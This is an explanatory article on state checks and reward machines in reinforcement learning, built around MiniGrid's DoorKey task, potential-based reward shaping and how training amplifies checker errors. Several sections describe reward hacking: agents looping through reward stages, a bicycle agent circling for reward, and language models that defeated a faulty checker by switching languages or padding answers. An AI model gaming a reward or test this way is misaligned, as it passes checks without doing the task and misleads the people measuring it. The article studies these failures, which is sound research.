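# Detecting task progress from environment state in reinforcement learning: checking whether a key is held or a door is open

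## What a state check is: the key and the door in a small grid world

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error to act in ways that earn a numerical reward. Much of this learning happens in simulators, programs that keep track of a small world and compute how it changes when the agent acts. A simulator stores its world as ordinary variables, so a researcher can write a few lines of code that read some of them and return true or false, depending on whether the agent holds a key, for example, or whether the door is open. This code is called a state check, or predicate. Researchers use state checks to break long tasks into steps, give rewards along the way and decide whether an attempt succeeded. All of these uses depend on the check testing what its author intended.

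### States, observations and rewards

At every step, the simulated world has a state, the full set of variables the simulator keeps. The agent's policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that chooses an action based on what the agent perceives. The simulator then moves to a new state and returns a reward, a single number. An episode runs from the starting position until the task ends or time runs out. Training adjusts the policy to raise the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, where rₜ is the reward at step t and γ is the discount factor, which is at least 0 and less than 1 and makes later rewards count for less. With γ at 0.99, a common setting, a reward 100 steps away counts for about 37% as much as an immediate one.

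MiniGrid is a widely used library of two-dimensional grid worlds. In *Minigrid & Miniworld* (2023), Chevalier-Boisvert, Dai and colleagues define its environments by a set of states X, a set of actions A, a set of observations O, a transition function T: X × A → X, a reward function R: X × A → ℝ, an observation function Ω: X → O and a discount factor γ. The observation function matters most for state checks because the agent receives only Ω(x), a partial view of the state x. In the usual set-up the agent sees a square of 7 × 7 cells and, as *Exploring through Random Curiosity with General Value Functions* (2022) notes, nothing behind walls or closed doors.

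A state check takes the state x itself as input, so it can return true because of a door in a room the agent has never seen. It can also return different results in two situations that look identical to the agent. The designer decides how much of the state the agent observes. In the key-and-door variant used in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026), for example, the agent also observes whether it has collected the key.

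### The DoorKey task

DoorKey is one of MiniGrid's standard tasks. A wall with a locked door divides the grid into two rooms. The agent and a key start in one room, and a green goal square is in the other. The mission text on the Farama Foundation's *Door Key* page reads "use the key to open the door and then get to the goal". The agent can turn left, turn right, move forward, pick up, drop, toggle (which opens doors) or signal that it is done. Reaching the goal at step t of a maximum of T gives a reward of 1 − 0.9t/T, so an agent that gets there in half the maximum number of steps receives 0.55. Running out of steps gives no reward. The reward is called sparse because picking up the key and unlocking the door give no reward by themselves.

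An untrained agent acts more or less at random and seldom completes this sequence. *Hardness in Markov Decision Processes* (2022) attributes the difficulty to two bottlenecks. The agent can pick up the key only in the very few states where it stands correctly in front of it, and it can open the door in only one state, with the key in hand and the door straight ahead. Until the agent passes both bottlenecks and then reaches the green square by chance, every episode returns zero and the learning algorithm has no basis for preferring one policy to another.

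The task is much harder to learn from the end reward alone on a larger grid. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained agents on that reward for 3,000 episodes using PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard learning algorithm. Averaged over ten training runs, the agents succeeded in 99.8% of their last 100 episodes on a 5 × 5 grid and 2.3% on an 8 × 8 grid. The rules were the same, but the larger grid has 36 cells inside its surrounding wall, compared with nine in the smaller one.

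### The checks, line by line

An obvious remedy is to tell the agent when it is making progress, which requires someone to define progress. In *ARM-FM*, Creus Castanyer, Mohamed and colleagues (2025) had the language model GPT-4o write the definitions as code, which they print in the paper. The code drives a reward machine, an automaton that gives rewards as checks become true. Each check is a Python function that takes one argument, the simulator object `env`, and the training loop runs the checks after every action.

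The function `has_key` returns `env.carrying is not None and env.carrying.type == "key"`. MiniGrid stores the object the agent is holding in `env.carrying`, or Python's empty value `None` if it holds nothing. The first condition prevents a crash, because `None` has no `type`, and the second checks that the object is a key. The function ignores colour, although a locked MiniGrid door opens only with a key of the same colour, according to a third-party *API Reference* for the library. This doesn't matter in DoorKey, which has only one key. For UnlockToUnlock, which has a yellow key and a red one, GPT-4o's checks do compare colours. A companion function, `not_has_key`, negates the test.

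`is_door_in_env_open` checks each cell in the grid and returns true as soon as it finds an object whose type is "door" and whose `is_open` flag is set. If it finds none, it returns false. It ignores the agent's position, the door's colour, and how the door came to be open.

`at_goal` reads the agent's coordinates from `env.agent_pos`, looks up that cell in the grid and returns true if it contains a goal tile. MiniGrid stores the agent's position separately from the grid, so the lookup finds the tile under the agent.

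### Conditions, events and records

All four functions test a condition, something that holds or fails to hold in the present state. That is easy to confuse with the event of its becoming true, or with a record that it was true at some point. If P(xₜ) stands for "the agent holds a key at step t", the event occurs at step t when P(xₜ) is true and P(xₜ₋₁) was false. The record is true at step t if P was true at any step up to and including t. Suppose an agent picks up the key at step 12, drops it at step 20 and picks it up again at step 25:

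| | Steps 1–11 | 12 | 13–19 | 20–24 | 25 | 26 on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Condition: key in hand | false | true | true | false | true | true |
| Event: key just picked up | false | true | false | false | true | false |
| Record: key held at some point | false | true | true | true | true | true |

A function that receives only the current state can test only the condition. Detecting the event also requires the previous value, and keeping a record requires memory that lasts for the whole episode. The *ARM-FM* prompts do not clearly separate the condition from the event. Under the prompt for writing the functions, a function should return true when the condition "holds in the current state", but under the prompt for criticising them, it should return true if and only if the predicate "becomes true" in that state.

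The names in the code also confuse states with events. In UnlockToUnlock, `lost_y_key` sounds like an event, but the function only checks that the agent is not holding a yellow key, so it returns true at the very start, before the agent has had a key to lose. The reward machine avoids this problem because it acts on `lost_y_key` only in the stage after the agent has picked up the yellow key, when not holding the key does mean that the agent has lost it.

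The distinction matters when a check is used to give rewards. Wang and colleagues print a reward function that Anthropic's Claude Haiku wrote for the 8 × 8 DoorKey. The function gives 0.2 when the agent first picks up the key, and records the pickup so that it can't give this reward again. It also gives 0.01 for every step the agent holds the key. An agent that delays for 100 steps while holding the key therefore collects 1.0, five times the reward for the pickup.

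Other tasks require a record of what the agent has done. In MiniGrid's RedBlueDoors, described in *The impact of intrinsic rewards on exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the agent must open the red door before the blue one. When both doors are open, the grid looks the same whichever the agent opened first, so checking that final state cannot show whether the order was correct.

KeyCorridor, another MiniGrid task, shows the reverse problem. The agent must find a key, unlock a door and pick up a ball behind it. *Sparsely Changing Latent States for Prediction and Planning in Partially Observable Domains* (2021) points out that the agent has to drop the key before it can take the ball, so it is not holding the key when it succeeds. A checker that required the key to be held at the end would fail every successful run, whereas one that recorded whether the key had been held would pass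 them.

### Four jobs for a check

A state check may simply mark a subgoal, an intermediate condition on the way to the goal. *CORE* (2026) applies this idea to agents that operate software. A code-writing model produces short Python "label functions", each of which returns yes or no to indicate whether the agent has completed one key step of a task.

A check can also trigger a reward. In the DoorKey setup of Creus Castanyer and colleagues, the agent receives 0.2 for getting the key, 0.3 for opening the door and 1.0 for reaching the goal, with a penalty of 0.2 for losing the key before the door is open.

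A state check can also end an episode. After each step, Gymnasium, the programming interface that MiniGrid follows, returns a flag to the training program indicating whether the episode has terminated. In DoorKey, reaching the goal sets that flag.

Finally, a researcher can use a check to score an evaluation. They run the policy many times and count the episodes in which the success checker (the check or group of checks that defines success) returns true. The Farama Foundation's *Unlock* page gives the whole mission of MiniGrid's Unlock task as "open the door", so testing whether one door is open is enough to determine success.

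One check often serves several of these purposes. In DoorKey, the test for reaching the goal gives the reward, ends the episode and determines success. This is convenient, but when the same check produces both the reward and the score, a mistake in it inflates both, and comparing them will not reveal the mistake.

### Written rules and learned judges

A state check applies a written rule to exact variables. The main alternative is a learned reward model, a neural network that estimates a score for behaviour from examples or images. Developers either train the network on examples of good and bad behaviour or give an existing model a description of the task and use it to score behaviour.

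Creus Castanyer and colleagues also tried a learned check on DoorKey. They used CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture matches a piece of text, to compare each frame with a sentence about a red triangle that has opened the door and reached the green square. Agents trained with the match score as their reward made no progress. A model like CLIP can misread a picture, whereas `has_key` reads `env.carrying` directly and always returns the same answer for the same state, so any error in a state check comes from its rule.

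### When the name and the test differ

`is_door_in_env_open` works in DoorKey because the map contains only one door, which starts locked. But MiniGrid also lets a map designer create a door that is already open, and on such a map the check is true before the agent has moved. The check would also fail in KeyCorridor, where the key is behind doors that are closed but unlocked. The first of these doors the agent opened while searching would satisfy the check, before the agent had found the key or opened the locked door.

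Creus Castanyer and colleagues did not use that function in KeyCorridor. They used `opened_red_door`, which has a different gap. Despite its name, it only checks whether the object in the agent's cell is an open red door. An agent opens a door from the neighbouring cell, so the check is still false when the door opens. It becomes true when the agent steps into the doorway and false again when the agent steps out, even though the door is still open.

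In a third example, from UnlockToUnlock, `entered_goal_room` tests only whether the agent's horizontal coordinate is below 5. This works when the goal room fills the left edge of the map, but on a mirror image of that map it would reward the agent for being at the wrong end.

A state check can make two kinds of error. A false acceptance occurs when the check returns success although the agent did not do the task as instructed, and a false rejection occurs when it returns failure although the agent did. The same function can make either error, depending on the instruction. If `opened_red_door` is the success checker for the instruction "open the red door", it wrongly rejects an agent that unlocks and opens the door but stays where it is. If it is the checker for KeyCorridor's actual mission, which according to the Farama Foundation's *Key Corridor* page ends only when the agent picks up the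 correct object, it wrongly accepts an agent that stops in the open doorway without touching the ball.

In the *ARM-FM* experiments, the gap did little harm. The doorway lies on the only route to the ball, and the environment still gave its own reward for the pickup, in addition to any reward from the checks. The agent reached near-perfect reward on KeyCorridor.

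## From checks to rewards: when subgoal bonuses keep the task intact

The doorway bonus in KeyCorridor did little harm because it was on the agent's way to the ball. On a different map, an agent might earn more by collecting bonuses than by finishing the task, or might finish it by a slower route. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a form of bonus that prevents both problems. Most designers, as Wang and colleagues note, use simpler bonuses without that guarantee, such as 0.2 for picking up a key. Whether these do harm depends on where they are and what the agent can do after collecting them.

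### What a reward machine is

A reward machine tracks an agent's progress through a task and gives rewards based on that progress. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the idea with a small workplace laid out as a grid. The agent must fetch coffee and take it to an office without breaking any decorations by stepping on them.

The definition starts from a set P of propositions, statements such as "the agent is at the coffee machine" that are true or false at each step. A simple reward machine over P has five parts:

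- U, a finite set of stages (Toro Icarte and colleagues call them states, but "stages" avoids confusion with the states of the environment);
- u₀, the stage in which every episode begins;
- F, a set of terminal stages, which end the task;
- δᵤ: U × 2ᴾ → U ∪ F, a function that gives the next stage;
- δᵣ: U × 2ᴾ → ℝ, a function that gives the reward.

The symbol 2ᴾ stands for the set of all subsets of P. Both functions therefore take two inputs, the current stage and the set of propositions that are true at this step.

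The labelling function L: S × A × S → 2ᴾ connects the machine to the simulator. Here S is the set of environment states and A is the set of actions. In code, L is the collection of state checks. Suppose the machine is in stage u and the agent's action a takes the environment from state s to state s′. The checks return the set σ = L(s, a, s′), the machine moves to stage δᵤ(u, σ), and the agent receives the reward δᵣ(u, σ).

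The reward machine for the coffee task needs two stages besides the terminal ones. Reaching the coffee machine moves the reward machine from the first stage to the second, with no reward. Reaching the office in the second stage ends the task with a reward of 1, and breaking a decoration in either stage ends it with no reward.

Because this labelling function takes the states before and after the action, it can detect events as well as conditions, unlike the ARM-FM functions.

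A reward machine can express any pattern of events that a regular expression can describe, including sequences, loops and branches. It has only a finite number of stages in which to store a count, so it cannot base rewards on one that grows without limit, such as the number of times the agent has visited a room.

### Why the policy needs to know the stage

When the agent is in a corridor between the coffee machine and the office, it should head for the machine if it doesn't have the coffee and for the office if it does. If the environment's state consists only of the agent's location, these two situations have the same state, so a policy that takes only that state as input must treat them alike.

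The reward has the same problem. Arriving at the office earns 1 if the agent has already fetched the coffee and 0 if it hasn't, even though the location and action are the same. Toro Icarte and colleagues call such a reward non-Markovian relative to the environment, meaning it depends on the history as well as the current state and action. It becomes Markovian if the policy takes in the pair (s, u), where u is the machine's stage. Standard learning algorithms then work on these pairs, and those proven to find optimal policies in ordinary problems will find them here too.

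The KeyCorridor machine in ARM-FM has a reward of this kind. Standing in a purple doorway without a key earns 0.1 in the first stage and nothing in the second. Creus Castanyer and colleagues attach a short instruction to each stage, such as "pick up a blue key", and give the policy a numerical encoding of the current stage's instruction so that it can distinguish the stages.

### The DoorKey machine, step by step

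GPT-4o's machine for DoorKey has four stages. It stays where it is, and gives no reward, unless one of these checks returns true:

| Current stage | Check | Next stage | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No key | `has_key` | Key held | +0.2 |
| Key held | `not_has_key` | No key | −0.2 |
| Key held | `is_door_in_env_open` | Door open | +0.3 |
| Door open | `at_goal` | Finished | +1.0 |

The agent that dropped the key receives 0.2 for picking it up at step 12, loses 0.2 for dropping it at step 20, and receives 0.2 again for picking it up at step 25. If it then opens the door at step 31 and reaches the green square at step 38, it receives another 0.3 and 1.0. Its rewards from the machine add up to 1.5, the same as if it had never dropped the key. MiniGrid's own reward for reaching the goal is added to this total.

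`has_key` stays true while the agent holds the key, but the agent gets the 0.2 reward only once per pickup because the machine leaves the "no key" stage as soon as it gives the reward. The "door open" stage records that the door has been opened, so dropping the key or closing the door afterward doesn't change the stage. This is reasonable, since the agent no longer needs the key.

The transition back to "no key" is easy to forget. GPT-4o's first machine for UnlockPickup, a related task, had no transition for an agent that drops the key, and a person had to ask for one. Without it, the machine would stay in the "key held" stage after a drop and direct the policy to open a door while the key lay on the floor. Adding the transition solves this but also makes the size of the penalty matter.

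### A loop that pays

Suppose the DoorKey machine returned to "no key" after a drop without taking anything away. The agent could pick up the key for 0.2, drop it, and pick it up again, earning 0.2 on every second step. At the discount factor of 0.99 that Creus Castanyer and colleagues used for DoorKey, repeating this forever would be worth, counted from the first pickup,

0.2 × (1 + 0.99² + 0.99⁴ + …) = 0.2 / (1 − 0.99²) ≈ 10.05.

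Finishing the task is worth less than 2.5, with 1.5 from the machine and less than 1 from the environment. A real episode has a time limit, but the loop is soon worth more than finishing. Fifteen pickups take 29 steps and are worth about 2.6.

With the penalty of 0.2 for dropping the key, the same loop is worth

0.2 × (1 − 0.99 + 0.99² − 0.99³ + …) = 0.2 / (1 + 0.99) ≈ 0.10.

That is half of what the agent gets for picking up the key once and keeping it. The value is still slightly above zero because each penalty comes one step after the bonus it cancels and is therefore discounted slightly more. But an agent that already holds the key would lose 0.2 by dropping it and regain only 0.198 by picking it up again on the next step, so it has no reason to drop it.

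Researchers encountered this problem long before language models wrote reward functions. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not punish it for riding away. The agent learned to circle its starting point at a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap, it collected a reward while riding towards the goal and received no penalty while riding away.

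*Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Klassen, 2016), a set of lecture slides on the paper by Ng and colleagues, gives an example with a few positions in a line. Each move has a reward of −1, reaching the goal has a reward of 100, and there is no discounting. If the designer adds 3 for each move towards the goal, a move forward yields 2 and a move back yields −1. Each trip forward and back then gains 1, and enough trips will outweigh any goal reward. If the designer also subtracts 3 for each move away from the goal, the round trip yields −2, the same as with no bonus.

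### Bonuses that cancel

Ng and colleagues turned this cancellation into a general rule. The designer chooses a function Φ, called a potential, that assigns a number to every state. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns the extra reward

F(s, a, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

A designer using a reward machine can base the potential on the stage. For DoorKey, natural choices are 0 for "no key", 0.2 for "key held", 0.5 for "door open", and 0 again once the episode ends. The table compares the resulting rewards with those of the ARM-FM machine at a discount factor of 0.99. Both columns count the machine's 1.0 for reaching the goal as the task reward.

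| What happens | ARM-FM machine | Task reward plus potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The agent picks up the key | +0.2 | +0.198 |
| It holds the key for another step | 0 | −0.002 |
| It drops the key before opening the door | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| It opens the door | +0.3 | +0.295 |
| It takes another step after opening the door | 0 | −0.005 |
| It reaches the goal | +1.0 | +0.5 |

The ARM-FM bonuses are close to differences between these potentials, but they leave out the factor γ, and the agent keeps the 0.5 it has earned when it reaches the goal. Under the potential-based rule, the agent gives all of it back. Picking up the key and dropping it on the next step now earns exactly zero in total, since the penalty of 0.2 is worth 0.198 after one step of discounting. Holding the key brings a small negative reward at every step, whereas Claude Haiku's reward function rewarded the agent for holding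 it.

To see why the best policy cannot change, add up the bonuses over an episode that passes through states s₀, s₁, …, s_N:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + … + γᴺ⁻¹[γΦ(s_N) − Φ(s_N₋₁)] = γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀).

Each potential between the first and the last appears twice, once with a plus and once with a minus, so these terms cancel (the sum telescopes). The total bonus depends only on where the episode started and ended. If the potential is zero at the end, the bonuses shift the return of every episode from the same starting state by the same amount, −Φ(s₀), so the policy with the highest expected return stays the same.

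Ng and colleagues reach the same result through the value of individual actions, in a proof that Klassen sets out line by line. Let Q*(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Adding the bonuses changes this value to Q*(s, a) − Φ(s). Because Φ(s) is the same for every action in s, the best action remains the best. Klassen adds that the same identity holds for policies that are not optimal, so a nearly optimal policy stays nearly optimal.

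Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any bonus without this form may make a suboptimal policy look best unless the designer knows more about the environment. Designers often do know more. In DoorKey, for example, every successful agent has to pick up the key and open the door, which limits the damage that a bonus for either could do.

The potential can be any function of the state, even a misleading one. *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) relies on this to let a vision-language model supply potentials that may be inaccurate and that change during training. Likewise, if a state check that is true at the wrong moments affects only the potential, the agent will get bonuses in the wrong places and may learn more slowly, but the best policy will stay the same. A faulty check that decides the goal reward can change the best policy, because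 the theorem preserves whichever policy is best under the task reward as written. When unreliable detectors leave the stage uncertain, *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) averages the potential over the stages the reward machine might be in.

A good potential makes learning faster. If Φ(s) equals the highest expected return from s, the optimal value of every state in the modified problem is zero and, as Klassen points out, learning becomes easy. Designers don't know that function in advance, so they approximate it. In one of Ng and colleagues' experiments, an agent on a grid had to collect four numbered flags in order and then reach a goal. The potential was −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where n is the number of subgoals reached and t is an estimated number of steps to the goal, so each flag raised the potential by t/5. The state had to include which flags had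 been collected, for the same reason that a policy needs the reward machine's current stage as input.

The theorem does not guarantee that shaping will help. Toro Icarte and colleagues computed potentials automatically from their reward machines, which sped up standard Q-learning in grid environments. But in a simulated box of bouncing balls, where positions and speeds vary continuously, adding the same kind of bonus made every method they tried worse at learning ten tasks together.

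### What happens when the episode ends

The argument above holds only if the potential is zero at the end of the episode, and this is easy to get wrong. Grześ (2017), in *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with two possible endings. The first has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10, and the second has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000. From a state with potential 0, at a discount factor of 0.99, the first earns 100 + 9.9 = 109.9 and the second earns 990. The agent will choose the second ending, which has no reward, even though every bonus follows the formula.

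Grześ's remedy is to set the potential to zero in the state where an episode ends, even if it ends because time has run out. If time runs out while a DoorKey agent is holding the key, the last bonus must be 0.99 × 0 − 0.2 = −0.2. If the code set the potential to zero only at the green square, agents that fail to reach it would keep part of their bonuses.

Setting all final potentials to zero can produce rewards that look like mistakes. In the coffee task, with a discount factor of 0.9, Toro Icarte and colleagues' method assigns a potential of −0.9 before the agent has the coffee and −1 afterwards. An agent that breaks a decoration before fetching the coffee goes from −0.9 to a final potential of 0 and receives a bonus of 0.9. But an agent that stays in the first stage indefinitely receives 0.09 at every step, for a discounted total of 0.09 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + …) = 0.9. Breaking the decoration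 is therefore no better than doing nothing, and delivering the coffee earns more than either. Early in training, before the agent has learned this, the immediate 0.9 may still attract it for a while.

### Proposition 1 and the profitable detour

Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that their machines are safe although they do not follow the formula. Their Proposition 1 makes two assumptions:

- no cycle of stages has a positive total reward;
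- the reward for finishing is strictly greater than the total an agent could collect without finishing.

According to the proposition, if both conditions hold, any policy that is optimal with the machine's rewards is also optimal for the original task, which gives a reward only for reaching the goal.

A subgoal bonus can change the optimal policy even if the agent can collect it only once and it is much smaller than the goal reward. Suppose the shortest route reaches a goal worth 1 at step 20. A subgoal off this route gives a one-time bonus of 0.1, and an agent that collects it at step 12 reaches the goal at step 24. With a discount factor of 0.99, the shortest route returns 0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.818. The detour returns 0.99²⁴ ≈ 0.786 from the goal and about 0.09 from the bonus, for a total of about 0.874. The bonus therefore makes the detour optimal, although the shortest route is optimal for the original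 task. Collecting this bonus at step 12 would still give a higher return than the shortest route if the detour added up to 11 steps.

The proof sketch shows why an agent should head for the goal instead of looping, but it does not compare routes to the goal. In a deterministic environment, that might be enough for someone who cares only whether the agent arrives. When actions have uncertain outcomes, the bonus can also reduce the chance of success. Ignoring discounting, an agent that accepts a 5% risk of never reaching the goal to collect the 0.1 bonus expects a return of 0.95 + 0.1 = 1.05, compared with 1 for the safe route without the bonus.

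Wang and colleagues take the same view of one-time bonuses in general, which stop the agent from collecting the same reward repeatedly but can still change which route it prefers. If a potential of 0.1 replaced the plain bonus, the agent would lose the 0.1 again by the end of the episode, and the short route would score 0.03 higher, as it did without the bonus.

Toro Icarte and colleagues found a similar effect when they trained a separate policy for each move between stages and rewarded it for completing that move quickly. In the office, the policy for fetching coffee went to the nearest coffee machine, even though another would have made the whole trip shorter. They also trained a simulated robot to run back and forth between two points. The separate policies ran at full speed to each point and overshot it, completing about six laps per episode. A single policy trained across all the stages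 learned to brake before the turn and completed nine.

Creus Castanyer and colleagues state that all the machines in their experiments satisfy the assumptions of Proposition 1. The DoorKey machine does, but the one they print for Meta-World, a collection of simulated robot-arm tasks, contains a positive cycle. The arm receives 0.2 for approaching an object and 0.4 for grasping it. If it lets go, it loses only 0.4 and returns to the first stage, where it can receive the 0.2 again. Each round therefore gains 0.2. If a round took three steps, the fewest the machine allows, repeating it forever at a discount factor of 0.99 would be worth about 6.9, whereas the rewards for completing the task total 2.9. A real release and grasp would take longer, so the loop would be worth less.

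A designer or language model that chooses a reward for each transition separately can easily let the agent gain reward by cycling through stages. Potentials prevent this because the designer chooses one number per stage and derives the rewards from those numbers. With potentials of 0, 0.2 and 0.6 for the first three Meta-World stages, letting go of the object would give a reward of −0.6, and no cycle could produce a net gain.

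The assumption about the final reward also fails in three of the other printed machines, if we count only the rewards the machines give. In Craftium, a Minecraft-like world, the agent receives 1.5 for collecting wood, stone and iron, then 1.25 for the diamond. This is less serious than a positive cycle because the agent needs those materials to reach the diamond and keeps the earlier rewards, so collecting them does not compete with finishing. The agent trained with this machine did learn to obtain the diamond.

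### When the machine allows only one order

DoorKey has only one possible order of subgoals, because the agent cannot open the door without the key, but many tasks allow several orders. A machine that lists the subgoals in a fixed order will give no credit to an agent that completes them in another, even if the result is just as good.

How much the agent loses from this depends on the checks. Suppose an agent needs wood and iron, and the machine requires the wood first. If its checks test whether the agent has each material, an agent that mines iron before cutting wood loses little. The machine advances when the agent gets the wood, then advances again on the next step because the agent already has iron. If the checks detect only the moment a material is collected, the earlier iron doesn't count, and the agent must go back for more. The best policy under this machine is then to fetch the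 wood first, even when the iron is right beside the agent and the wood is on the far side of the map.

A reward machine can let an agent complete subgoals in either order if it has enough stages. Toro Icarte and colleagues' machine for delivering coffee and mail has one stage for when the agent has only the coffee, another for only the mail, and a third for both. The designer still has to anticipate every acceptable order and method.

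Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) generate these possibilities automatically in *Maximally Permissive Reward Machines*. Their method starts from a planning domain, which lists high-level actions with their preconditions and effects. In their main example, an agent in a grid world must build a bridge. It can make an iron bridge from wood and iron at a factory, or a rope bridge from wood and grass at a toolshed. A planning algorithm finds every partial-order plan for the goal, where each plan is a set of actions with only the necessary ordering constraints. The iron-bridge plan requires the agent to have wood and iron before it uses the factory, but the agent can collect them in either order.

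The method then builds one machine that accepts every sequence consistent with any of these plans. For the bridge, two partial-order plans and four sequences produce a machine with nine stages, including the final one. The agent receives a reward of −1 for every step until it reaches the goal, so the best policy finishes soonest.

Varricchione and colleagues prove that, from every starting state, the best policy under this machine is at least as good as the best policy under a machine built from a single partial-order plan. That policy is in turn at least as good as the best one under a machine built from a single fixed sequence. The proof works because a machine that accepts more sequences still allows every policy that a stricter one allows.

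The experiments covered three tasks, with ten maps for each task and 10 million training steps per agent. The agents with the permissive machine earned the highest rewards on all three tasks. On one map, where the agent had to collect either gold or a gem, the agent with the permissive machine collected the gem in 60 steps. An agent trained on a single plan that required a rope bridge to the gold took 63 steps. Another, whose plan required an iron bridge, could not complete the task by the end of training.

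Because the extra freedom gives agents more possibilities to explore, those with permissive machines took longer to reach their best performance on every task. The number of plans can also grow exponentially with the number of high-level actions. Arbitrary bonuses are still unsafe when several routes are accepted, because an agent may choose a slower route that has larger bonuses. A related conflict arises when subtasks can be done in any order, since finishing one quickly can lengthen the task as a whole. *Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Unordered Tasks* (2025) tries to prevent this by making the reward for a subtask depend on how long it took.

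Varricchione and colleagues also give a condition under which the permissive machine leads to the fastest possible solution. The planning domain must be adequate for the goal, meaning that some fastest solution passes through the events of one of the plans, in an order that plan allows. If the designer leaves grass out of the domain, the planner cannot find the plan for a rope bridge, and the machine guides every agent to the factory, including those that start next to the grass and the toolshed.

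## Why training seeks out the gaps in an incomplete check

Leaving the rope bridge out of a reward machine causes a false rejection, which narrows what the agent can learn. A false acceptance is usually more harmful, because it rewards the wrong behaviour, and training makes rewarded behaviour more common. How much more common the wrong behaviour becomes depends mainly on how often the untrained agent does it by chance and how much reward the agent gets for it.

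### Two sets of outcomes

Let C be the set of outcomes a check accepts, and G the set of outcomes in which the agent did the task as intended. False acceptances are in C but not in G, and false rejections are in G but not in C. If `opened_red_door` were the check applied to the final state in KeyCorridor, C would contain the attempts that end in the open doorway, and G would contain the attempts that end with the agent holding the ball.

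A benchmark reports P(C), the share of attempts that the check accepts, although its readers want to know P(G). The two differ by

P(C) − P(G) = P(false acceptance) − P(false rejection).

False acceptances and false rejections can cancel out in the measured success rate. A check that wrongly accepts 10% of attempts and wrongly rejects another 10% gives the correct success rate, even though it classifies a fifth of the attempts incorrectly.

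The errors do not cancel out in training. An agent whose correct behaviour earns nothing can look for another correct behaviour that the check accepts. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, tested an extreme case while training language models to add and subtract decimals. Their checker rejected every correct answer written in English. One model switched to Chinese, and another padded its answers with repeated English words, which confused the language detector. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. But if a checker rejects every correct answer to some kind of problem, the model has nothing to learn from on those problems.

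### A worked example

In an example with invented numbers, an untrained policy accidentally passes the check without doing the task in 1% of attempts and does the task in 0.1%. The check accepts both kinds of attempt, so each earns a reward of 1, and the other 98.9% of attempts earn 0.

A simple way to train a policy is to have it imitate the attempts that the check accepted. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (Russo, 2026) analyses this method. In its exact form, the method multiplies the probability of each behaviour by its reward and divides by the average reward. The average here is 0.011, so the probability of the accidental behaviour rises from 1% to 0.01/0.011 ≈ 90.9%, and the probability of doing the task rises from 0.1% to 9.1%.

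More training does not improve this mixture. For a choice made once per episode, *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) shows that the probability of a behaviour b after k rounds is proportional to π₀(b) × R(b)ᵏ, where π₀(b) is its starting probability and R(b) its reward. Two behaviours with the same reward therefore keep their starting ratio, in this case 10:1. A common safeguard, penalising movement away from the starting policy, does not change this ratio either. With a penalty of strength β, according to *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026), the best policy is proportional to π₀(b) × exp(R(b)/β), which multiplies the starting probabilities of equally rewarded behaviours by the same factor.

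The success rate measured by the check is now 100%. The true success rate has also risen, from 0.1% to 9.1%, so someone who watched a few recordings would see real improvement alongside the false acceptances.

### Why a softmax gradient widens the ratio

Many algorithms instead adjust the policy by following the gradient of expected reward. Suppose each behaviour i has an adjustable score zᵢ, and the policy chooses it with the softmax probability pᵢ = exp(zᵢ)/Σₖ exp(zₖ). The gradient moves zᵢ at the rate pᵢaᵢ, where the advantage aᵢ is the behaviour's reward minus the average reward. The factor pᵢ appears because a behaviour contributes to the update only as often as the policy tries it. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, derive the effect on the ratio of two behaviours:

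d/dt log(pᵢ/pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ.

In the example, both accepted behaviours start with an advantage of 1 − 0.011 = 0.989. But the accidental one is ten times as common, so its score rises ten times as fast and the ratio of accidental to intended behaviour grows. The table's values are calculated from the exact gradient, treating all failures as a single behaviour.

| | Untrained | Reward-scaled update, at the end | Softmax gradient, check accepts 50% | Softmax gradient, check accepts 90% |
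|---|---|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.1% | 9.1% | 0.58% | 0.35% |
| False acceptances per true success | 10 | 10 | 86 | 256 |

The true success rate peaks when the check accepts about half of all attempts. It then declines while the reported rate continues to rise, and falls below the untrained policy's 0.1% once the check accepts more than about 99% of attempts.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026) reach the same conclusion in *Rate or Fate?* for GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. Among equally rewarded behaviours, the one that starts out most common eventually takes over. When they add a penalty for changing the policy too much at each step, the ratio between the probabilities of those behaviours stays constant in their equations. In a small experiment in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO trained a policy to choose among answers,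 three of which were correct. By step 299, almost all the probability was on one of those three. A real policy network does not store a separate score for each behaviour, so these equations show the direction of the pressure more reliably than its size.

### Rare routes and costly routes

If the task instead started at 1% and the accident at 0.1%, the reward-scaled update would end with 9% false acceptances, and the softmax gradient would favour the task. A false acceptance with a one-in-a-million probability would probably never appear in 100,000 attempts. In these simple models, one with a probability of exactly zero stays at zero under both kinds of update.

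But a route to reward that is rare at first can become common later. If a check has a fault that applies only in the second room of DoorKey, an agent that can't yet open the door won't encounter it, but may once it learns to use the key. Egashira and colleagues saw something similar when their checker accepted any answer containing a particular three-word phrase. When a rare phrase tended to appear with correct answers, it spread as the model improved, and learning then stalled because the phrase alone earned the reward. Rare phrases that tended to appear with wrong answers died out.

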